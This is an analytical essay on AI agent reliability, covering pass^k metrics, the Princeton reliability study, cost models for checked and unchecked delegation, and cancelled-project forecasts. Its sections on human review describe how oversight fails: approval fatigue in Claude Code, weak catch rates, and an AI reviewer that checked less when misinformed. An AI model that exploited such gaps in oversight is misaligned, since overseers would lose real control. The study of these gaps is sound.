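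A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It found that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

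These figures come from real work, but researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the rising success rate understates the progress. But if they have learned to keep the tasks agents would almost certainly fail, the rate overstates how well agents would do on the remaining work. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also inflate the rate, since a subtle mistake is more likely than an obvious one to leave the outcome in doubt. If the classifier misses such a mistake, it may count the task as a success.

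### Why the workplace figures are lower

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is much lower than a 50% horizon of a working week would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with horizons from internal data at OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. Naam estimates METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

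Part of this gap seems to come from comparing different models. When Naam estimates horizons for the models covered by the internal data, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations, since METR did not measure them directly.

One objection Naam considers is that some workplace tasks are impossible. An employee may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, whereas a benchmark task normally has a solution. This could have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, no agent can exceed 80%. The effect on the 50% horizon is smaller, since with a tenth of tasks impossible, an agent needs to complete only 56% of the others to reach 50%.

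OpenAI's figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. Its success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours, so its 50% horizon is probably around two hours. That is about ten times the 80% horizon that Naam's ratio implies, whereas in METR's original data the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon. Success at OpenAI therefore falls more gradually as tasks get longer, as it would if many short tasks failed for reasons unrelated to length.

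The kind of task may predict an agent's success better than its length does. Drew Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that the time a task takes a human predicts success well on METR's software tasks. But they cite two studies in which it did not: METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, and work by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A firm deciding where to trust an agent would do better to measure the agent's success separately on each kind of job.

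### The same average from different agents

Even a separate success rate for each kind of job may not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose a steady agent fails the same 10% of tasks on every attempt, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success each time it tries any task. If each agent tries every task once, both score about 90%.

Repeated attempts tell them apart. Researchers often use pass^*k*, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

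pass^*k* = the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on nine tenths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so pass^5 is 90%. For the erratic agent, pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59%. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between these two extremes.

The erratic agent does better on the related measure pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With five attempts, it scores 99.999%, while the steady agent still scores 90%. So a firm that can recognise good work reliably and cheaply might prefer the erratic agent, because the firm can try again after a failure.

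Without such a check, the steady agent is much easier to use. Once a trial has shown which tasks it fails, the firm can give that tenth of the work to people. With the erratic agent, the firm has to review everything or accept that one result in ten is wrong.

Sending the difficult tasks to people works only if somebody can recognise them in advance. A trial might show that an airline's agent always fails when a booking combines two fares, and a simple rule can then send every such booking to a person. If the failures have nothing visible in common, the airline can't tell from the trial which new tasks the agent will fail. The agent's confidence could still help identify them if it is lower on those tasks.

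### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested for repeatability and warning signs. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to users, changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

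Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. At the end of each run, the agent rated its confidence. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks. Given enough runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. With only five runs, agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would score about 0.71, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions were from run to run and how much its cost and running time varied.

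Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when somebody rewords its instructions scores 0.9.

Predictability has three measures:

- Calibration compares stated confidence with results. Tasks on which the agent is 80% confident should succeed 80% of the time.
- Discrimination takes every pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success.
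- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Discrimination matters most for deciding which results to review. If the erratic agent gives a confidence of 90% on every task, it is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable Brier score of 0.91. But its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so measured predictability can rise simply because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and always gives a confidence of 99% scores 0.99.

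Safety is calculated as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare disasters. The formula has a little of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of its tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 2%. An airline might well care which of the two it has.

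### What has improved

Over the two years of model releases, success rates rose substantially while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. The individual measures moved very differently:

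| Measure | Result across the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Consistent outcomes | Low throughout, with little improvement |
| Robustness to rewording | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the latest ones |
| Robustness to tool faults and new formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
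| Safety | Far fewer violations in the best recent models |

Agents thus coped well when a tool failed but could have trouble when the same request was worded differently. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but the order varied. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The recent models still committed some violations, but serious ones were rare.

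The lack of progress on discrimination is a problem for a firm that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which results to review. Better calibration lets the firm estimate more accurately how many results will be wrong, but on GAIA, confidence was no better than before at distinguishing the wrong results from the correct ones.

Rabanser and colleagues think the results are uneven because developers have worked on some properties more than others. Calibration and safety improved enough to suggest that developers deliberately trained for them. If so, consistency could also improve once developers train for it, which would suggest that unreliability will delay agents' autonomy rather than permanently limit it. The study cannot settle this, because nobody has yet shown that training for consistency produces a comparable improvement.

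Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers' explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring method may also contribute. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets the same perfect consistency score as one that succeeds five times, so a weak model can score well by failing the same tasks every time.

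The test settings may have hidden some progress in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which tend to be newer, do not let users change the temperature, so they ran on the default settings. Any extra randomness would have counted against them. They were still generally more reliable than their counterparts without reasoning, but the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy.

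The two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of what agents do. The τ-bench scores are based on only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points. Errors in a benchmark can make agents look less reliable than they are. Agents were noticeably better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys do not seem to explain the low consistency scores.

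### How often repeated runs agree

METR's data give a more favourable picture of consistency. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs by 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes a person.

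Most of the agents' failures on these tasks are therefore closer to the steady pattern than to the erratic one. Something about a particular task, beyond its length, makes a particular model succeed or fail at it again and again. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this in their own statistical model. They first predict a success rate *m* from the task's difficulty and the model's ability. The actual chance of success on that task then varies around *m*, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how far. The chance that two runs both succeed is

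*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The runs are independent at ρ = 0 and always agree at ρ = 1. Their formula gives the following results for an agent with *m* = 90% on every task. The middle value of ρ is only an illustration.

| ρ | pass^5 | Five runs all agree | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (erratic agent) | 59% | 59% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 81% | 0.82 |
| 1 (steady agent) | 90% | 100% | 1 |

The 83% agreement in METR's data seems to conflict with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. The difference in scoring cannot explain this conflict, because if every set in METR's data had five runs, 83% agreement would correspond to a consistency score between 0.84 and 0.89, which is not low.

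The choice of tasks and models probably explains more. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and its models range from very weak to very strong. In many pairings, the model is therefore almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed, so repeated runs agree. Agreement is lower near a model's limit. In the original time-horizon data, GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon. Faults shared by runs that start together, which Zhao tried to exclude, could also raise the agreement in METR's data. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while GAIA's are more open-ended, so an agent can more easily go wrong in a different way each time.

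Together, the two studies suggest that a firm does better to give an agent work well within its abilities, where it should succeed nearly every time. Agents are least consistent on the hardest tasks they can manage, which are also the tasks that attract news coverage when a new model completes one.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that developers may only need to make agents more capable if agents are consistent on tasks well within their abilities. The arithmetic partly supports this, because an agent's pass^5 is at least the fifth power of its average success rate. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have a pass^5 of at least 95%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time must have a pass^5 of at least 99.5%.

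Rabanser and colleagues, however, argue that capability and reliability are separate qualities, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very dependable within its limits. In their results, two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The success rates agents reach on difficult work also guarantee little consistency. An average of 80% guarantees only that pass^5 is at least 33%.

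Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much damage their failures do and how much warning they give. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time could delete a database in the one case in a thousand where it fails, and be fully confident while doing so. The success rate may also hold only for the wording and conditions of the test.

Rabanser and colleagues also note that the qualities they measure are not always desirable. A bank that has to audit its agent may want it to take the same steps every time, but a designer who asks for five logos wants them to differ. They suggest leaving out the measure of similar steps for creative work. Consistent outcomes can also be undesirable, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

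The objection seems strongest for a task that stays the same while agents improve. Agents that are erratic at a two-hour job today may do it almost without fail in a few years, when the job is far below their limit. Unreliability would then only have delayed handing the job over to them. But people give better agents longer and harder jobs, where the agents are again near their limit and inconsistent. A firm would therefore keep encountering unreliable agents even if every task eventually became safe to delegate.

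How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether anyone checks its work. Epoch began to automate its charts when the agent got them right most of the time, which is enough if somebody checks each chart before publication. For work that nobody checks, a firm might want five runs in a row to succeed 99.9% of the time. If failures are random, the agent would need an average success rate of 99.98%.

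## When it pays to leave an agent unchecked

How reliable an agent must be before a firm can stop reviewing its work depends on the costs of a failure, of a check and of having a person do the job instead. The firm therefore has no reason to demand a 99.98% success rate on every task.

### The agent against a person

Suppose a finished task is worth *V* to a firm. A person does it for *h* and always succeeds, so the firm gains *V* − *h*. An agent costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails and nobody notices, the firm gets nothing for the task and also loses *L*, for example because the agent corrupted its records. On average, leaving the agent unchecked gains *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*. This beats the person when

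(1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*) < *h* − *c*

The left side is the expected cost of failure, and the right side is the saving on labour. If *V* is $200, *h* is $100 and *c* is $5, the agent saves $95 per task. If *L* is $1,000, each failure costs $1,200, and the agent has to succeed at least 92.1% of the time. If *L* is $100,000, it has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. A firm that could not survive a $100,000 loss would want an even higher rate, since the formula only compares averages.

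### Adding a check

Now suppose the firm can pay *v* for a perfect check before the result takes effect, and a person redoes any failed work. The firm always gets *V* in the end, and spends *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. That is cheaper than giving the job to a person in the first place when

*p* > (*c* + *v*)/*h*

With a $30 check, the agent needs a success rate of only 35%. *V* and *L* have dropped out because no failure gets through.

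The check also raises the bar for unchecked work, which now has to beat a checked agent as well as a person. It does so only when (1 − *p*)(*V* + *L* − *h*) is less than *v*. The cheapest arrangement is therefore:

| Arrangement | Success rate if *L* = $1,000 | Success rate if *L* = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | below 35% | below 35% |
| The agent does it and a person checks | 35% to 97.3% | 35% to 99.97% |
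| The agent does it unchecked | above 97.3% | above 99.97% |

Unreliability can thus keep firms from leaving agents' work unreviewed even when they use agents heavily. An agent with a 90% success rate could do every task of this kind at a firm that still reviews each one. A survey of how many firms use agents would not show this effect.

When people have to check agents' work, reviewers' time limits how much the agents can do. If checking takes 30% as long as doing the task, even a flawless agent lets the same staff finish at most 3.3 times as many tasks. Lijo (2026) calculates this limit in *Counting the Bandages* for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes all the other drafts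 from scratch, the whole process is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If no draft needs repair, it is 3.56 times as fast. OpenAI announced a speed-up of roughly 100 times, but that figure leaves out review time.

When measured in minutes instead of dollars, the rule above requires 28% of GPT-5's drafts to be acceptable. So checked delegation saved a little time even with a model whose drafts usually lost to the expert's.

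Checking makes up a larger share of the cost as agents improve. At a 99% success rate, the firm in the example spends $36 per task, $30 of it to look for a failure that occurs once in a hundred tasks. This is Gwern's argument for removing the overseer, but when *L* is $100,000, the check is still worth the $30.

### When people make mistakes too

If a person succeeds with probability *r*, and a person's failures cost as much as an agent's, the unchecked agent beats the person when (*r* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) is less than *h* − *c*. Each percentage point of human error lowers the success rate the agent needs by one point. Against a person who succeeds 95% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of 87.1% when *L* is $1,000 and 94.9% when *L* is $100,000, compared with 92.1% and 99.9% against a person who never fails.

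When failures are expensive, the agent has to be about as good as the person it replaces. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for high-stakes unsupervised work, but that would be too strict for a job in which people fail one time in twenty. However, an employee's mistake is usually easier to contain than an agent's, because a firm may run thousands of copies of one agent and the same mistake can spread across many jobs before anybody notices.

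### When the check misses failures

The assumption of a perfect check matters much more. If the check catches only a share *s* of failures, the average cost of checked delegation becomes

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*sh* + (1 − *s*)(*V* + *L*)]

As before, the person always succeeds and the check costs $30. The table gives the range of success rates in which checked delegation is the cheapest option.

| Failures caught | *L* = $1,000 | *L* = $100,000 |
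|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% to 97.3% | 35% to 99.97% |
| 90% | 69% to 97.0% | 99.4% to 99.97% |
| 50% | 90% to 94.5% | 99.87% to 99.94% |

If a failure causes a $100,000 loss and the check misses one failure in ten, the agent's required success rate rises from 35% to 99.4%. A mediocre agent with a reviewer can then no longer replace a person, so unreliability limits how much agents are used as well as how much autonomy they have. If the check catches fewer than about a third of failures, it isn't worth its $30 cost at any success rate, because either the person or the unchecked agent is always cheaper.

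*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should review a figure when its probability of being correct is below 1 − *r*H − (cost of review)/(loss from an error), where *r*H is the error rate after review. The threshold varies within a document because a mistake in one field can cost far more than a mistake in another. The rule also depends on good discrimination, which has not improved on GAIA.

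### How well people review

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on excessive reliance on machines covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, or relying on automated advice, from bias, or adopting the advice without independently verifying it, and traced both to how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

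Such experiments may exaggerate the problem in real workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of the bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it among such experts reported a much weaker effect. With so few studies this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people check properly when they know the work and care about the result.

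The most direct evidence on agents comes from the approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of them and describes "approval fatigue" developing as prompts accumulate. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Partway through each session, one prompt asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command instead of the expected one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, according to a Hyrax blog post. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

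The 13.6% catch rate may be too low, because testers in a trial have less to lose than developers working on their own systems, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Even so, it is far below the catch rate of one third that a $30 check needs. If a click costs ten cents and the loss is $1,000, the click pays for itself unless failures are rarer than about one in 1,500. The danger is that the firm counts the click as a check and gives the agent more freedom because of it.

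Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual prompts. People may read more carefully when one decision covers a lot of work, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

*Human-in-the-loop theater*, an entry in the technology consultancy Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (November 2026), uses its title as a name for human review that is "an empty approval step rather than a real check". *Technology Radar* attributes the problem to volume, because developers now run several agents at once and review cannot keep up. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, not a measurement, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose an error takes 15 minutes to find on average, and the chance that it remains unfound falls exponentially with review time. A reviewer with 16 jobs in an eight-hour day could spend 30 minutes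 on each and would catch 86% of errors. With 40 jobs, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each and catch 55%.

### Why a sensible reviewer may stop looking

Even an attentive reviewer can miss errors. Lijo treats checking as a search with the same exponential curve, and asks how long a reviewer should go on. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets past the reviewer. Further checking is worth the time while more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts would still go out with an error. A reviewer who stops at that point lets through errors in 0.85% of jobs, whether the agent makes them in 5% of drafts or in 50%. A better agent therefore shortens the review but doesn't improve the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Below that rate, the reviewer should stop checking.

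This reviewer has to know the agent's error rate. Underestimating it tenfold saves about 12 minutes per job, as long as the true rate is above 8.5%, but the extra errors make the total time lost 33.5 minutes higher. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested how the stated error rate affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo gave the reviewer this rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in nine. It corrected every error it looked up, so it missed errors only because it checked less. Human reviewers may respond differently.

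Reviewers also don't bear the full cost of a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to use an AI system and how hard to check it, while the employer cares only about the outcome and its cost. Suppose a missed failure costs the firm $1,200 but costs the reviewer only the equivalent of $100 in blame, and somebody else redoes failed work. A check that takes $30 of effort is worth it to the reviewer only if the agent fails more than 30% of the time, but the firm wants it whenever the agent fails more than 2.7% of the time. In the model, a more accurate AI system can therefore make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they rationally stop checking. A tiny change in a modeled worker's skill at finding errors can also move the worker from careful checking to none.

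### Actions that nobody can undo

In the calculations so far, the check always comes before the damage. But many of an agent's actions take effect during the task, so a reviewer who checks only the finished job may find a database already deleted. If one failure in ten does its damage before the check, the effect is about the same as if the check missed one in ten. With a $100,000 loss, the agent again needs a success rate of 99.4%.

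The firm can require approval just before a dangerous action, which means more prompts, or it can make the action reversible. If a backup cuts the loss from $100,000 to $1,000, the success rate at which unchecked work becomes better than checked work falls from 99.97% to 97.3%. For many tasks, making the action reversible is likely to be easier than removing at least nine tenths of the agent's remaining failures.

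### Checks that cost as much as the work

Some results take as long to check as to produce. To check a legal argument, a reviewer may have to read all the same cases. In Epoch's pilot experiment, the write-up didn't show that GPT-6 Astra had set the output limit too low, so finding the mistake required going through the setup. Once *v* reaches *h* − *c*, or $95 in the example, checked delegation doesn't pay even with a flawless agent. If *L* is $1,000, the firm keeps the job with a person until the agent's reliability passes 92.1%, and then has reason to use the agent without checking its work.

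Without a period of checked use, though, the firm has trouble finding out when the agent is reliable enough to leave unchecked. Lijo points out that after a run of checks with no failures, a firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of checks. To show that $30 checks are no longer worthwhile, the firm in the example needs about 110 checks in a row without a failure when *L* is $1,000, and about 10,000, at a cost of $300,000, when *L* is $100,000. Careless checks and checks on a different kind of task would not count, and a new version of the agent may restart the count. On high-stakes work, review could therefore continue for years after it is no longer needed, because reliability is hard to measure.

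### The economics of verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of the whole economy on the cost of checking. In this theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result equals an expert's wage, times the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show up. People can afford to verify a task only if the cost is below a budget, *B*. Catalini, Hui and Wu conclude that agents will be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and that firms will still find it profitable to give them that work.

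Practitioners report the same bottleneck. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), on a June retreat for senior technologists, lists among its main findings that verification has replaced writing code as the constraint. Verification also causes the ceiling of 3.3 times in the example, although that ceiling applies only to work that people check.

The low cost of agents is not enough by itself to explain why they would be left unchecked. In the example, making the agent free would lower the reliability it needs to be a better choice than a person only from 92.1% to 91.7%, and the agent's cost, *c*, has no effect on the choice between checked and unchecked work. Cheap agents could still have an indirect effect by producing so much work that reviewers become scarce. If the price of a check doubles to $60, the reliability needed to skip it falls from 97.3% to 94.5%. Cheap agents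 also make it worthwhile to do tasks that were never worth a person's time. A $30 check costs more than a $20 task is worth, so either an agent does the task unchecked or nobody does it.

Firms would also leave agents unchecked too early if other people bore the losses. If outsiders bear $99,000 of a $100,000 loss, the firm gains from replacing a person once the agent is 92.1% reliable, whereas it would need 99.9% if it bore the whole loss. Catalini and colleagues make this kind of externality central to their argument, and its size depends on liability law and insurance.

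Treating unverified work as worthless goes too far. A check is worth (1 − *p*)(*V* + *L* − *h*), so the most a firm should pay for one falls as the agent improves. If an uncaught failure loses the firm $1,000, a check is worth $110 at a 90% success rate and $11 at 99%. The task becomes "unaffordable" to verify because failures have become rare. At 99%, the firm gains an average of $183 per task from the unchecked agent and $164 from the checked one. Concern about unverified work is better justified when a failure loses the firm $100,000, because the same unchecked agent then loses it $807 per task on average.

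Catalini and colleagues also expect there to be fewer competent reviewers, because agents are taking over the routine work that teaches juniors to recognise mistakes. Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat raised the same fear in several sessions. This is still mostly a prediction, but Catalini and colleagues cite evidence of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. If they are right, reviewers will catch fewer failures just as agents take on more consequential work. Suppose a failure loses $100,000. If the share of failures that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%, the highest failure rate at which a checked agent is still cheaper than a person drops from one in 155 to about one in 770.

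## Forecasts and counts of cancelled agent projects

If an agent costs more than it saves, with or without checks, a firm can end the project. People often cite such cancellations as evidence that unreliability is holding agents back, usually quoting a forecast. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

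### What Gartner predicted

The press release gives no method for the 40% forecast. Its only survey data come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people attending a webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll asked about investment, so it can't show how many projects will be cancelled. The forecast is probably the judgement of Gartner's analysts.

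The forecast will also be hard to score, because the release doesn't define a project or a cancellation. If 100 projects were under way in June 2025 and 45 of them end before the deadline, the forecast would be correct. But if firms also start 200 more projects and drop 40 of those by then, the share is 85 out of 300, or 28%. A rush of new projects could make the forecast look wrong even if the original ones did as badly as predicted.

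According to an estimate in the same release, only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI are "real". The rest engage in "agent washing", relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents. Some of the cancelled projects may therefore never have involved an agent. However, the estimate counts vendors rather than projects, and a few large vendors could have most of the customers.

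Gartner expected agents to spread despite the cancellations. It predicted in the same release that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024, and that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by then. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of business applications would include "task-specific" agents by 2026. That is a higher share at an earlier date, perhaps because the second forecast includes simpler agents.

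Gartner's forecast that over 40% of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 was still in circulation more than a year later. *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a DIGITAL X article about a Gartner talk in Japan in August 2026, repeats it. Gartner does not seem to have published a count of actual cancellations, and the forecast's deadline is a year away.

Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian trade press, reports another Gartner prediction, that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agent systems that a vendor's own engineers built for them. The main reasons given are rising costs and the customers' inability to develop the systems once the engineers leave. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, unless they overhauled their workforce planning.

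### Counts of abandoned projects

Surveys of what firms have already abandoned are better evidence than forecasts, but most cover AI in general rather than agents. The best-known count is from S&P Global (2025), which surveyed 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works) before they reached regular use.

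The 42% is a share of companies and Gartner's 40% is a share of projects, so their similarity is a coincidence. The 42% may also look more like a retreat from AI than it was. If every company ran three trials and dropped each with a probability of 46%, 44% of companies would drop at least two by chance alone. A company that dropped two could still put the third into regular use.

People cite *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's NANDA project, as showing that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, the most alarming figure. Descriptions of its sample differ. One lists 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while another lists interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Both include a review of about 300 public AI projects.

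The usual reading of the 95% also seems to be wrong. According to the study, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot got a tool into production, a failure rate of 75%, and some of the remaining pilots may still have been running. The study also defined success strictly, as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in the study's conclusion that firms need AI systems that can learn and remember.

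Hale (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This figure also covers AI projects in general, not just agents, and it counts any firm that has abandoned at least one. If each firm had ten projects and a 7% chance of abandoning each one, about 52% of firms would have abandoned at least one.

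A project that has not reached production may be unfinished rather than cancelled. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders involved in their companies' AI work, found that only 25% had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. But a company that starts pilots faster than it finishes them would have a low share in production even if it never cancelled any.

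### How many firms use agents

Estimates of the share of firms that already have agents in regular use range from 17% to 77%. The lowest is from Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, and the highest is from a November 2026 post on the *Featured Blogs* page of Forrester, another research and advisory firm. The estimates in between come from Reuters Events' *The Enterprise Reality Check on Scaling AI*, from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), and from *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* by the software vendor ChapsVision.

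| Source | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 2,501 technology executives | 17% of organisations had deployed agents |
| Reuters Events | 1,853 enterprise leaders | 21% had agentic AI in production |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 40% at large firms and 22% at smaller ones were scaling agents |
| ChapsVision | 740 senior leaders at very large firms | 51% had agents in live production |
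| Forrester | People who make decisions about AI | 77% had at least one agentic application in production |

Timing explains part of the spread. Gartner (2025) collected its answers in May and June 2025 but was still using the 17% figure in 2026. Another 42% of the organisations planned to deploy agents within a year. If they all did, the share would have reached 59% by mid-2026.

Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* acknowledges that the sample for its 2025 survey leaned towards advanced adopters, because it consisted of decision-makers at organisations already deploying AI. If the 2026 survey recruited the same way, the 77% figure is too high for firms in general.

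The figures may depend most on how an agent is defined. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders were adopting agentic AI, but that only a small minority had it in "meaningful production" beyond chatbots with a few agent-like features. ChapsVision seems to doubt its own 51% figure, because it calls it "eye-popping" and presents it under a heading about a misconception.

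Surveys that repeat the same question avoid some of these problems. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who reported scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at firms with revenues above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% at smaller firms. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, agents were still uncommon within any one part of a business. 12% of respondents reported scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

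The rise at large firms is evidence against a general retreat from agents. The flat figure for smaller firms is more ambiguous. Few of them may have started or stopped scaling agents, or many may have started while about as many stopped. The totals are consistent with both, but only the second would involve many cancellations.

### Whether unreliability is the reason

An unreliable agent is expensive to use, so unreliability can lead to cancellation even though Gartner does not name it among its three reasons. In the earlier example of a $100 job, a $5 agent and a $30 check, the checked agent saves $55 per task at a 90% success rate and $25 at 60%. Suppose the project also costs $50,000 a year to maintain and handles 1,500 tasks in that time. The agent saves $82,500 at the higher success rate, which covers the maintenance, but only $37,500 at the lower rate, which does not. In the second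 case, the firm cancels the project and might well give "unclear business value" as the reason.

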